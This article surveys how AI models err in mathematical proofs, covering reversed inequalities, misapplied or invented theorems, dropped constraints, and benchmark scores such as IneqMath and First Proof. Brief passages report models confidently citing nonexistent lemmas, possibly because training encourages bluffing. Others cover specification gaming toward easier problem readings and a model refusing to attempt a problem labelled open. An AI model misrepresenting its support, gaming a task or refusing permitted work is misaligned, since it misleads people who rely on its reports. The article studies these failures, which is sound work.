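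Now let X, Y and Z be three copies of one fair bit. Y determines X, so I(X;Y) = 1. Someone who knows Z already knows X and learns nothing from Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Here conditioning on Z lowers the mutual information by one bit.

The exact change is

I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − I(X;Z).

If Z is independent of X, the term I(X;Z) vanishes, and conditioning on Z cannot lower the mutual information between X and Y. If Z depends on X only through Y, the term I(X;Z|Y) vanishes, and conditioning on Z cannot raise it. A proof that compares the two quantities must establish one of these conditions or justify the inequality another way.

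The choice caused difficulty in another proof about entangled games. In *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, Jain (2026) needed to measure how hard it is for each player to prepare their share of a quantum state from their own question. An existing unconditioned measure equals 1 bit when both players always receive the same random bit, even if the state is fixed and they have nothing to do. One natural conditional measure is zero for states that the players cannot prepare without communicating, and another is 1 bit for states that they can easily prepare. Jain instead used a difference of relative entropies that compares the state with one that keeps the original correlation between the questions.

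A bound on a probability can also fail when the probability is conditioned on earlier events. For example, an event with an overall probability of 0.1 can be certain after one particular history. *Retraction Note* (2026) concerns a theoretical computer science paper with this flaw. The argument needed a bound in one lemma to hold given the past of the process, but a referee noticed that it held only overall. Every result in the paper relied on that lemma. The note does not mention a language model.

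### Complementary events and OpenAI's greedy lemma

When a proof switches from an event to its complement, both the number and the direction of the inequality change. "The probability of success is at least 0.9" becomes "the probability of failure is at most 0.1". In a note of August 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki reported an error of this kind in a lemma from OpenAI's repetition proof. They found a test on the average probability of success where the next step needed a large probability of failure.

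The lemma starts from a strategy that wins all n copies of a game with probability ϑ. For any tolerance δ between 0 and 1 such that ln(1/ϑ)/δ is less than n, the lemma states that some set D of at most ln(1/ϑ)/δ copies has two properties. The players win every copy in D with probability at least ϑ, and when they do, they win the remaining copies with an average probability of at least 1 − δ. For n = 100, ϑ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, D has at most 46 members. The theorem's proof then turns one of the remaining copies into a strategy for the single game. If the repeated game were too easy to win, that strategy would win with probability above the single game's value, which is impossible.

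The proof builds D greedily, starting from the empty set. At each step, it considers the average probability of losing a remaining copy, given that the players win every copy in D. If this average exceeds δ, some remaining copy has a probability of loss above δ, and the proof adds that copy to D. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning every copy in D by less than 1 − δ. That probability cannot fall below ϑ, because winning all n copies includes winning those in D. The process therefore stops within the stated number of steps, and the average is then at most δ, as the lemma requires.

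Now suppose the test checks whether the average probability of *winning* exceeds δ. Let δ = 0.1, and suppose the players win each of 100 copies independently with probability 0.95. The average is above 0.1, so the proof requires a copy that the players lose with probability above 0.1. No such copy exists, since they lose each one with probability 0.05.

The reversed test can also stop too early. Suppose two players who could win every copy agree to win them all with probability 0.05 and otherwise lose them all on purpose. The average probability of winning is 0.05, below δ, so the process stops at once with D empty. By the lemma, the average should be at least 0.9. The correct test adds one copy to D, and once the players have won that copy, they are certain to win the rest.

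The repair is to test for failure, or equivalently to continue while the average probability of success is below 1 − δ. Changing "greater than δ" to "less than δ" would not be enough, because the process would then stop once the average probability of success reached 0.1 instead of 0.9.

The original error itself is uncertain, because the two tests differ only by a bar over one letter. W with index i means winning copy i, and a bar over the W changes the meaning to losing it. The text extracted from OpenAI's PDF has no bar in the test, but it has a space between the W and the i that the neighbouring formulas lack. The next line contains the phrase "individual conditional failure", which fits the barred version. Typesetting software can draw a bar as a line instead of a character, and such lines vanish when a program extracts the text, so the bar may have been on the page all along. Copies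 of the paper may also differ, because OpenAI planned small updates to it in the week of August 6, according to Howlett's article about credit for earlier work, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

In either case, the lemma's statement is true, so the error does not affect later papers that use it. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* takes the statement as given and does not repeat the proof. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) proves a similar lemma with the test in the correct direction, and obtains a high probability of success in every copy. OpenAI's lemma controls only the average across copies, so with 54 copies remaining, an average of 0.9 allows the players to lose five of them every time.

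The repair also doesn't change the harder parts of the theorem. The new idea in OpenAI's proof, a way to handle conditioning on an event that may be exponentially unlikely, is in a different lemma. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the theorem was correct because it reportedly had a Lean proof, but had not yet checked the argument. Yuen, who had proved a slower decay in 2016, complained that OpenAI's paper elaborates on routine material and introduces its main idea with little explanation.

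### Why do models make these slips?

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives only indirect evidence about the causes. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* comes closest, with 104 of its 200 test problems requiring a model to choose the relation between two expressions, such as ≤, ≥ or =. But none of the judge models that review the reasoning checks specifically for a wrong direction. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of releasing 372 results in October 2026, but these totals do not show how many involved a reversed inequality.

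A model can get the direction wrong by trying a few convenient numbers and treating the pattern as proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* lists this reliance on toy cases among the common flaws. Lack of space for reasoning does not seem to be the main problem, because the step-wise accuracy of o1, an older OpenAI model, stayed at 8 percent when the researchers raised its output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (pieces of words). The grading incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe may explain why a model states a doubtful line confidently, but not why the inequality in that line points the wrong way.

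Other explanations are conjecture. A reversed inequality differs from the correct one by a single symbol, and both symbols are common in mathematical writing, so a model trained to predict likely continuations may have only a weak signal about which one is right. The desired conclusion may also influence the choice, and Gemini's false bound was a convenient one. Damaged training text is another possibility. If converting papers to plain text drops the bar that turns "won" into "not won", a model could learn from proofs in which success and failure are swapped. Training similar models on clean and damaged copies of the same proofs could test this last idea.

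### Quick tests for direction

Trying extreme cases is often the fastest way to check an inequality's direction. Useful cases include a channel with noise 0 or ½ and a game whose players always win. In the greedy lemma, such players have an average success of 1, but the reversed test would require a copy of the game that they often lose.

An equality case shows where a bound is tight, and a nearby point then shows its direction. A training problem in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* concerns the sum

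√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²).

The sum equals 3√2/2, or about 2.12, at a = b = c = ½, and 3 at a = b = c = 0. So 3√2/2 cannot be an upper bound, and the published solution proves that it is a lower bound. Because the sum equals this bound at a = b = c = ½, "strictly greater than" would be wrong.

Substituting numbers works best away from symmetric points. Another of the training problems asks how

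(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c

compares with √a + √b + √c + 3 for positive numbers whose product is 1. At a = b = c = 1 both sides equal 6, which might suggest that they are always equal. At a = 4 and b = c = ½, the first expression is about 13.2 and the second about 6.4, so only "at least" can be right. The numbers must satisfy the conditions of the problem. At a = b = c = 0.01 the first expression is 0.6 and the second is 3.3, but this does not refute the inequality, because the product of the three numbers is not 1.

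A single valid counterexample refutes a general claim, but no number of successful trials proves one.

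## How do models misapply named theorems?

A model can misuse a theorem in four ways. It can fail to check a condition, quote a similar but different version of the theorem, cite the claim it has to prove, or cite a theorem that does not exist. A reader often cannot tell from the proof alone whether a theorem is invented or misapplied, though strictly only a real theorem can be misapplied.

Many documented examples come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that expert referees graded 39 solutions to the second batch's ten problems in June 2026. The solutions came from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call publicly available models. Newer systems do better. *Continual Graph Memory and Community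 Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the third batch's ten problems and a harness called ProofCouncil solved nine.

### Unchecked conditions

The circle is the shortest smooth closed curve that encloses a given area. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's attempt to prove this with the Lagrange multiplier method, which finds candidates for a minimum under a constraint. The method shows that if a shortest curve exists, it has constant curvature and is therefore a circle. The model concluded that the circle is the shortest, but it never showed that a shortest curve exists. An expert reviewer marked this omission as a fatal error.

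The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number. If a largest whole number exists, it must be 1, because any whole number n above 1 has a larger square, n². But there is no largest whole number. The model's conclusion is true because a shortest curve does exist, but its existence needs its own proof.

A theorem's conditions are harder to check at research level. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote for three problems from First Proof's first batch. One proof relied on an integral formula by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika. The formula is real, but it applies to integrals without an extra factor called a twist. The integral in the problem had a twist, and Gemini used the formula as though the twist made no difference.

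### Independence and Markov chains in information theory

The entropy power inequality is a good example of a theorem whose formula does not reveal its main condition. For a continuous random quantity X with probability density f, the differential entropy h(X) is the average of log₂(1/f(X)). The entropy power is

P(X) = 2^(2h(X)) / (2πe).

The constant 2πe makes the entropy power of a Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity equal to its variance. The theorem states that if X and Y are independent, then

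P(X + Y) ≥ P(X) + P(Y).

Let X be a standard Gaussian, with variance 1, and let Y = −X/2. Then Y and the sum X + Y = X/2 are both Gaussian with variance 0.25. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the inequality fails. This could happen in practice if X is noise and a sender who knows it in advance transmits −X/2 to cancel half of it. If Y had the same distribution but were independent of X, the sum would have variance 1.25 and the two sides would be equal.

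The entropy power inequality, which holds that the entropy power of a sum of independent random variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers, becomes false if "independent" is replaced with "uncorrelated". Suppose X is a standard Gaussian and a fair coin, tossed independently of X, decides whether Y is X/2 or −X/2. Then X and Y are uncorrelated Gaussians with variances 1 and 0.25, so their entropy powers add up to 1.25. X + Y is 3X/2 or X/2 with equal probability, so its variance is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. But X + Y is not Gaussian, and only a Gaussian has an entropy power as large as its variance, so the entropy power of X + Y is less than 1.25.

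The data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), requires X, Y and Z to form a Markov chain, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y. In the earlier example of a bit hidden by a coin toss, let N record the coin, so that X and N are independent fair bits, Y = X⊕N and I(X;Y) = 0. Now let

Z = Y⊕N = X⊕N⊕N = X.

Then I(X;Z) = 1. The processing that produces Z uses N as well as Y, so a proof that described Z as "processed from Y" and cited the data processing inequality would wrongly conclude that 1 ≤ 0.

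If N′ is a fresh fair bit, independent of both X and N, then X, Y and Y⊕N′ do form a Markov chain, and Y⊕N′ reveals nothing about X. The invalid step is written the same way, except with N in place of N′.

A proof can test the condition by calculating I(X;Z|Y), which is zero exactly when X, Y and Z form a Markov chain. In general,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

For Z = Y⊕N, the last term is H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z) = 1 − 0 = 1, so this bound correctly allows Z to carry one bit. Another repair is to apply the data processing inequality to the pair (Y, N), which determines Z.

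### Neighbouring versions of a theorem

A wrong version can differ from the true theorem by a word or two, as when Gemini quoted a consequence of the Bonami–Beckner inequality for high levels instead of low ones. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that a certain random process has only one invariant distribution (a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs). It cited a theorem that gives a property for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, but wrote "everywhere" and used the property for every starting point.

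The exceptions matter even for a process with two states, a and b, that never leaves the state in which it starts. The distribution that puts all its probability on a is invariant. It gives b probability zero, so a statement that holds for almost every starting point under this distribution need not hold for b. Such a statement therefore cannot rule out a second invariant distribution, the one that puts all its probability on b. All three referees rejected ChatGPT's solution for this error.

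Citing the wrong version of a theorem does not always ruin a proof. For a problem about Möbius bands, ChatGPT credited a smooth construction to a 1930 paper by Sadowsky, but Sadowsky's construction has only a continuous first derivative. Halpern and Weaver published a smooth one in 1977, so citing their paper instead repairs the step. ProofCouncil made a more serious mistake on a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence, when it cited a general fact from a source that proves only a special case. The referees thought the general fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

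### Citing the claim itself

Guo and colleagues give a school-level example of a circular citation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to prove that AB + BC > AC in any triangle ABC. The model started from the principle that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. That principle, applied to the path from A to C through B, restates the triangle inequality, so the proof assumes what it should prove.

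Given a metric geometry problem contributed by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. The desired result followed trivially from the quoted theorem, and all three referees noticed the error.

Models can also misapply theorems from real sources. Momus, a harness from Princeton, cited Richard Schwartz's theorem that a paper Möbius band must be at least √3 times as long as it is wide. The referees said a bound of this kind was essentially the required result. The theorem also did not apply, because the maps in the problem did not preserve distances within each triangle of the band.

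### Theorems that do not exist

In their solutions to a problem in discrete probability, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness that uses the same model each relied on two invented lemmas that they attributed to published work. The referees did not find the lemmas in the cited sources, and they constructed an explicit counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would be a version of Csóka's conjecture, which was open at the time, so the model had cited an unproved statement as known.

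Models can also invent definitions. Momus based a solution on a false definition of "proper proximality", a property of certain algebras of operators, and cited a paper that predated the general definition.

### Why does a famous name hide the error?

Mathematicians routinely cite a theorem by name instead of proving it. This saves space, but it usually leaves out the theorem's conditions as well as its proof. A reader who recognises the name and remembers the conclusion may not notice an error. The information needed to spot it may also be several pages away, like the line that defines N in the data processing example.

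Some prompts may make models more likely to attach a well-known theorem's name to a difficult step they cannot justify. Kong and colleagues, for example, let models cite any general theorem "famous enough to have a Wikipedia page" and told them that using obscure results would earn a score of zero. Even so, they attributed only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs to a misapplied theorem. Their problems were at the level of university exams, and research proofs probably offer more opportunities for this error because they depend on more outside results.

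Checking that a cited work exists does not show whether its theorem applies. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee extracted 22 citations from their eight proofs, and a program matched 16 to real papers. They could not confirm that any of the other six was invented, yet every proof contained at least one important claim with no valid support.

They also used a program to flag phrases such as "standard argument" and "well-known", and a second model to judge whether each flagged sentence hid a gap. All five gaps the second model confirmed were real, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, which the search missed, Gemini had applied a theorem or formula in the wrong setting without any telltale phrase. Eight proofs from one older model are too few to show how common this is, but the misses illustrate why checking the wording is not enough.

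The error is often in the hardest step of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. The detail can make the whole proof look careful. In its solution about invariant distributions, ChatGPT labelled the property it needed the "key point", then derived it from the misquoted theorem. The referees thought that a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in competition mathematics, models often produce elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem.

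### Checking theorems against outside sources

Woodruff and colleagues recommend a check with three steps:

1. Ask the model to list every external theorem that the proof needs.
2. Find the formal statement of each theorem in a textbook or through a web search.
3. Give these statements back to the model and have it write a self-contained proof from them.

Looking up a theorem's exact statement exposes invented theorems and misstated ones, such as Gemini's version of the Bonami–Beckner bound. Someone must then check whether the proof satisfies the theorem's conditions. Woodruff and colleagues suggest using the model for this step too, although its answer also needs checking.

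One of their case studies concerned Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a given set of points, possibly through extra junctions. Gemini had a map from one set of points to another that never increased a distance, and tried to prove that the shortest network for the second set is no longer than the shortest for the first. The proof requires extending the map to the junctions of the first network, still without increasing any distance. Kirszbraun's extension theorem guarantees that such an extension exists.

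Kirszbraun's theorem applies here because both sets of points lie in spaces with Euclidean distance. With other distances, it can fail. Suppose the distance between two points in the plane is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. The points (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are each 2 apart, and each is 1 away from the origin. A map to the corners of an ordinary equilateral triangle with side 2 preserves the distances between the three points. But it cannot extend to the origin without increasing a distance, because every point in the plane is at least 1.15 away from one of the corners. A proof that cited the theorem for this distance would name a real theorem and quote its conclusion correctly, but the step would be false.

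Woodruff and colleagues also found that giving the model relevant papers significantly improved its ability to write correct proofs in specialised fields. But when a paper described the problem as an open conjecture, the model sometimes refused to attempt it. They solved this by removing the paper and supplying only the problem and the definitions.

Some systems automate part of the check. Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, can search the web for known results while it writes a proof, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each cited theorem with the exact statement in its source. Before adding a dedicated citation check, An, Ye and colleagues found faults in a high percentage of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced in research-level proofs, though they give no figure.

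First Proof's second batch suggests that automated checks help but miss a good deal. The referees flagged incorrect citations in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Six came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used alone, although its prompt asked for "careful citations", and two came from each of the three harnesses, which tried to check their references. Two of the harnesses relied mainly on the same GPT-5.5 Pro model, so their checks may explain the difference. But the harnesses also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, and ten problems are a small sample.

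A list of external theorems also covers only the steps that the model identifies as depending on one. In one of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, Gemini expanded a power of a sum as in ordinary algebra, but the terms were random fields, for which that expansion needs corrections. Gemini named no theorem for this step, so there was nothing to look up.

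## What happens when a proof forgets a constraint?

A proof that drops a constraint solves a different problem, often correctly. Whether its conclusion also holds for the original problem depends on what the constraint ruled out. Woodruff and colleagues list dropped constraints and misapplied theorems among the recurring errors of their Gemini models, but give no count.

When the task is to find a maximum, dropping a constraint can only add candidates to those that satisfy all the constraints, so the maximum can rise but never fall. An upper bound for the larger set still holds for the original one, though it may be much too high. But the best candidate in the larger set may violate the dropped constraint.

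### A feasible set that silently grows

Among continuous random quantities with variance σ², a Gaussian has the largest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πeσ²). At variance 1 this is about 2.05 bits. Without the variance limit there is no maximum. A uniform quantity on [0, 1024] has a variance of 1024²/12, about 87,000, and an entropy of log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. Doubling the length of the interval adds another bit. A uniform quantity with variance 1 covers an interval of length √12 ≈ 3.46 and has an entropy of only 1.79 bits, below the Gaussian's 2.05, as the theorem requires.

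A limit that several quantities share is easier to overlook. Suppose a sender transmits two numbers, and each picks up independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The power of a transmission is the average square of the number sent. The two powers may add up to at most 1. A transmission with power P conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. A proof that maximizes each transmission separately, at power 1, gets ½ + ½ = 1 bit. It uses the right formula both times, but the total power is 2. The true maximum is 2 · ½ log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits, with power ½ for each transmission. Adding up the powers in the claimed solution would reveal the mistake.

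### Removing the Boolean constraint on purpose

Mathematicians often remove a constraint deliberately, because the larger problem is easier and its maximum is an upper bound for the original. This is called a relaxation. Gemini's use of one on a stronger variant of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture shows how much a single constraint can matter, though it was not a hallucination, because Gemini removed the constraint openly.

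Take a balanced rule with outputs 0 and 1, and let q(x) be the probability that it outputs 1 after noise acts on the string x. For a dictator at α = 0.1, q is 0.9 on half of all strings and 0.1 on the other half. According to the variant, no balanced rule has a larger average of q log₂ q than a dictator, whose average is −0.234. This would imply the original conjecture for balanced rules, because the mutual information is 1 plus the averages of q log₂ q and (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The second average is the average of q log₂ q for the rule with its outputs swapped, which is also balanced.

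Only some functions q come from a Boolean rule, meaning a rule that always outputs 0 or 1. The relaxation drops the requirement that q come from such a rule. It still requires that q average ½ and that the average of q² be no more than the dictator's, which is 0.41 at this noise level.

Gemini found that the dictator is only a saddle point of the relaxed problem, meaning that some small changes to it raise the average of q log₂ q and others lower it. Splitting the low value 0.1 into about 0.15 and 0.05 raises the average to −0.228, while splitting the high value into about 0.95 and 0.85 lowers it to −0.236. Both changes also need small shifts elsewhere to satisfy the two remaining constraints. The Boolean constraint rules out the first change because it allows only outputs of 0 and 1. If the strings have two bits, undoing the noise on the split values gives an output of about −0.07 for one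 of the four strings.

At the relaxed maximum, q is 0.82 on about 61 percent of strings and 0 on the rest. The average of q log₂ q is then −0.143, which gives an upper bound of 0.714 bits on the mutual information. The bound is true, but it does not prove the conjecture, because a dictator conveys only 0.531 bits. No balanced rule can reach the relaxed maximum, because noise can turn any string into any other, so q is never exactly 0.

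The lemma that describes this maximum also omits a small constraint. It requires q to equal 0.82 on exactly 2ⁿ/1.64 strings, which is never a whole number. The upper bound still holds, because requiring a whole number can only lower the maximum, but no function on n-bit strings attains the bound.

The researchers then proposed a shortcut. The quantity to maximize is convex, so its maximum lies on the boundary of the relaxed set, and they asked whether Gemini could argue that the best boundary point is a dictator. Gemini replied that nobody had shown that this point comes from a balanced Boolean rule, which was the constraint the researchers were about to drop.

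A better relaxation requires that undoing the noise on q gives values between 0 and 1. This still allows values such as 0.3, but a convex function on this set reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners are exactly the balanced Boolean rules, so the new problem has the same maximum as the original, and the dictator is at least a local maximum again. Gemini tried but failed to prove that the dictator is the global maximum.

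### A bound on coefficients that failed after padding

Another case study by Woodruff and colleagues concerns a chain of D learners that predict a yes-or-no label. Each learner sees some of the input's features and the previous learner's score, and computes its own score as a weighted sum of these. Any M consecutive learners together see all the features. The researchers wanted to bound how much worse the last learner is than the best predictor of the same kind that sees every feature.

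Gemini first claimed a bound proportional to M²/D, although the known result for a similar problem has M/√D. With M = 3 and D = 900, M²/D is 0.01 and M/√D is 0.1. The proof was wrong, and it also added a major assumption, that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards at or above a fixed rate in every direction). In a fresh session, Gemini proved the same statement correctly, still assuming strong convexity.

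The researchers then asked for a condition closer to those in the earlier work. Gemini returned the weaker bound, M/√D, and assumed that the absolute values of each learner's coefficients sum to at most a fixed limit. The researchers believed the theorem and its proof were correct, but asked Gemini to look for flaws.

Gemini found a problem in the proof that the researchers had missed. The proof compared a learner's coefficients with those of the best predictor, but the two lists referred to different inputs. A learner has coefficients for a few features and an earlier score, while the best predictor has coefficients for all the features. Gemini suggested padding the learner's list with zeros for the features the learner does not see, then adding the coefficients contained in the earlier score.

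Zeros leave the sum of absolute values unchanged, but the added coefficients can make it grow quickly. Suppose each learner's score is one new feature plus twice the previous score. Each learner's own coefficients, 1 and 2, add up to 3 however long the chain is. But written in terms of the features, the tenth score has coefficients 1, 2, 4, ..., 512, which add up to 1023. The proof needed a limit on the combined lists that did not depend on the length of the chain, but the assumption limited only each learner's own list.

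The researchers thought it unreasonable to assume such a limit, so they changed the theorem to require one only for the best predictor. Gemini's final proof avoids the comparison. A learner's errors average to zero when weighted by any feature it sees. In a long chain, some block of M learners barely reduces the loss, so their predictions are nearly the same. Since the block covers every feature, the last learner's errors nearly average to zero when weighted by any feature, and that learner is close to the best predictor.

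A model can find a flaw in a proof it has just written. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, saw this when they built the research agent Aletheia. Separating the final answer from the reasoning that led to it, and adding suitable prompts, helped the model find flaws it had missed. They suggest that it may miss them at first because training encourages bluffing, or because a long line of reasoning makes a wrong answer seem better supported than it is.

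### Quantifiers that change places

Proving that each case has a limit is weaker than proving that one limit holds for all cases. In a proof, the difference is often the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose a sender repeats a bit several times over a binary symmetric channel and the receiver takes a majority vote. For every crossover probability α below ½, some number of repetitions brings the probability of error below 1 percent, but no single number works for every α. Five repetitions give an error probability of 0.9 percent at α = 0.1 and 41 percent at α = 0.45.

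*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar slip in Aletheia's solution to a problem about distances between points in the plane, number 652 in Thomas Bloom's online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia bounded a count of distances by (c + ε)√n for any positive ε, then let ε shrink to zero. Feng, Trinh and colleagues warned that this could fail because a smaller ε may require a larger n. They removed the unnecessary ε, and the conclusion stood. Letting n grow first and shrinking ε afterwards would also have worked.

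### Assumptions added without notice

An extra assumption shrinks the set of cases a proof covers. An and colleagues saw models strengthen an assumption, restrict the domain or prove only a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. They do not report how often this happened.

A proof may need an assumption that appears nowhere in its text. The task in a strengthened form of Erdős problem 75 is to find an infinite graph, a network of points and links, with two properties. Colouring the points so that linked points always differ must take ℵ₁ colours, the smallest uncountable infinity, and any n of the points must include a fixed fraction with no links among them. An internal Google model gave a construction, but Feng and colleagues found an invalid step and repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite size lies between that of the whole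 numbers and that of the real numbers. This hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, so the repaired theorem is conditional, although the model had presented its result as unconditional.

The problem statement was also missing a constraint before any model worked on it. Erdős meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but he left this out of a 1995 paper, and Bloom's website reproduced that version. The graph in the repaired proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so the proof does not answer the intended question.

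### Easier readings of the Erdős problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders marked 12 of these as ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended, and reached a definite verdict on the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
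| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 mathematically sound answers, about four in five addressed a question that Erdős did not mean to ask, often one with a trivial solution. Of the 13 that addressed the right question, nine were to problems already solved in the literature and four seemed to be new.

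Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous notation or definitions, because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's website uses. For example, "convolution" can mean a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to n or over pairs that multiply to n. For n = 6, the first includes the pair 1 and 5, and the second includes 2 and 3. Other problems were missing a condition because of an error on the website or in Erdős's own papers. In many of the 50 answers, therefore, the missing constraint had never been in the prompt.

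Problem 654 is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample that places all the points on two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. Each point on one line is equally far from both members of any pair on the other line, so every point has fewer than ¾n different distances. The version in earlier papers also forbids three points on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that version too, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues counted the problem as partly solved.

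Training may also push models towards easier readings. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited loopholes in a task. They did not study proofs, but An and colleagues see the altered problems in their own experiments as closely related. The Erdős figures do not show how much training and missing definitions each contributed, since both lead to the same answers. Running the problems again with the website's conventions in the prompt would help to distinguish the two causes.

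The ratio of four in five also reflects the choice of problems. If the intended question has gone unsolved for years and another reading is trivial, most correct answers will address the trivial reading. The ratio should be much lower for clearly worded problems of ordinary difficulty. Models have also advanced since then. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that all ten of OpenAI's August 2026 results came with Lean certificates.

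The original wording of Erdős problem 728, which asks when certain products of factorials divide one another, is ambiguous. According to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), the AI-generated solution answers a stronger, non-trivial version that its authors took to be the intended one.

### Comparing the proof with the problem

Before it examines individual steps, the proof system that An and colleagues built compares the original problem, word by word, with the claim that the proof establishes. Any changed quantifier, added assumption or restricted domain counts as a failure. Formal proofs need a similar comparison between the theorem and its Lean version.

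A proof can also drop a constraint partway through, even if its opening and closing statements are both correct. A reader can find such a gap by checking where the proof uses each condition. If it never uses one, either the condition is unnecessary or the proof has dropped it, and an example that violates only that condition can show which. For instance, a proof that entropy is at most 2.05 bits must use the variance limit, because a quantity uniform on [0, 1024] has 10 bits of entropy.

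Neither check would have exposed the flaw in Erdős problem 75, where the website had copied the 1995 paper accurately. Feng and colleagues learned of the missing condition only when they consulted outside experts.

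## How often do these errors occur, and do harder problems bring more of them?

Language models still write many faulty proofs, especially for harder problems. In *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not earn full credit on 43.5 percent of its proofs. But no study gives separate rates for reversed inequalities, misapplied theorems and dropped constraints. A problem's school level is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

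### Right answers with faulty steps

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* compares two scores on its benchmark, IneqMath. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems answered correctly, whatever the reasoning. Step-wise accuracy also requires every step to pass the check.

Olympiad medallists wrote the 200 test problems, and each problem has a short answer that is easy to grade. In 96 of them, the model has to find the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b (here, C = 2). In the other 104, it has to choose the relation between two expressions from six options: ≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these. A random guess at the relation is right one time in six, so a right answer alone is weak evidence that the argument is valid.

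Five judge models examine each solution. One compares the final answer with the reference answer, and has to recognise, for example, that 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number. The others each look for one kind of flaw:

- a general conclusion drawn from a few numerical examples, or "toy cases"
- a missing or unjustified step
- a rounded value, such as 1.414 for √2, where the proof needs the exact one
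- a miscalculation, which the judge finds by turning the arithmetic into Python code.

A solution counts towards step-wise accuracy only if it passes all five.

The researchers compared the judges with human labels on a separate set of solutions. The answer judge matched the human labels every time. The judges for logical gaps and rounding matched them 96 percent of the time, the toy-case judge 91 percent and the calculation judge only 71 percent. If the four step judges erred independently, all four would be right on only about 60 percent of solutions (0.96 · 0.96 · 0.91 · 0.71 ≈ 0.60). The combined verdict should be more reliable, because a solution with two flaws still fails if the judges catch only one. A single judge that checked for every kind of error at once agreed poorly with the human labels.

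### Scores on IneqMath

Researchers tested 29 models in 2025. On average, they answered 43 percent of the problems correctly, but only 5 percent of the problems got both a correct answer and a solution that passed every check of its steps. The gap was largest for xAI's Grok 3 mini, at 65.5 percentage points. It answered 143 of 200 problems correctly, and only 12 of those solutions passed every check.

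Larger models gave more right answers, but the share of sound solutions hardly changed. The version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) answered 42 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 35 percent for the version with 7 billion. Their step-wise accuracies were 2.5 and 3 percent, respectively.

The paper also found diminishing returns from longer reasoning, most clearly for o1. But the IneqMath leaderboard, which includes later runs, shows much larger gains for some models. Each cell below gives final-answer accuracy, then step-wise accuracy.

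| Model | Limit of 10,000 tokens | Limit of 30,000 or 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5%, 28.0% | 66.5%, 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0%, 6.0% | 68.0%, 43.5% |
| o3 | 37.0%, 21.0% | 72.0%, 37.0% |
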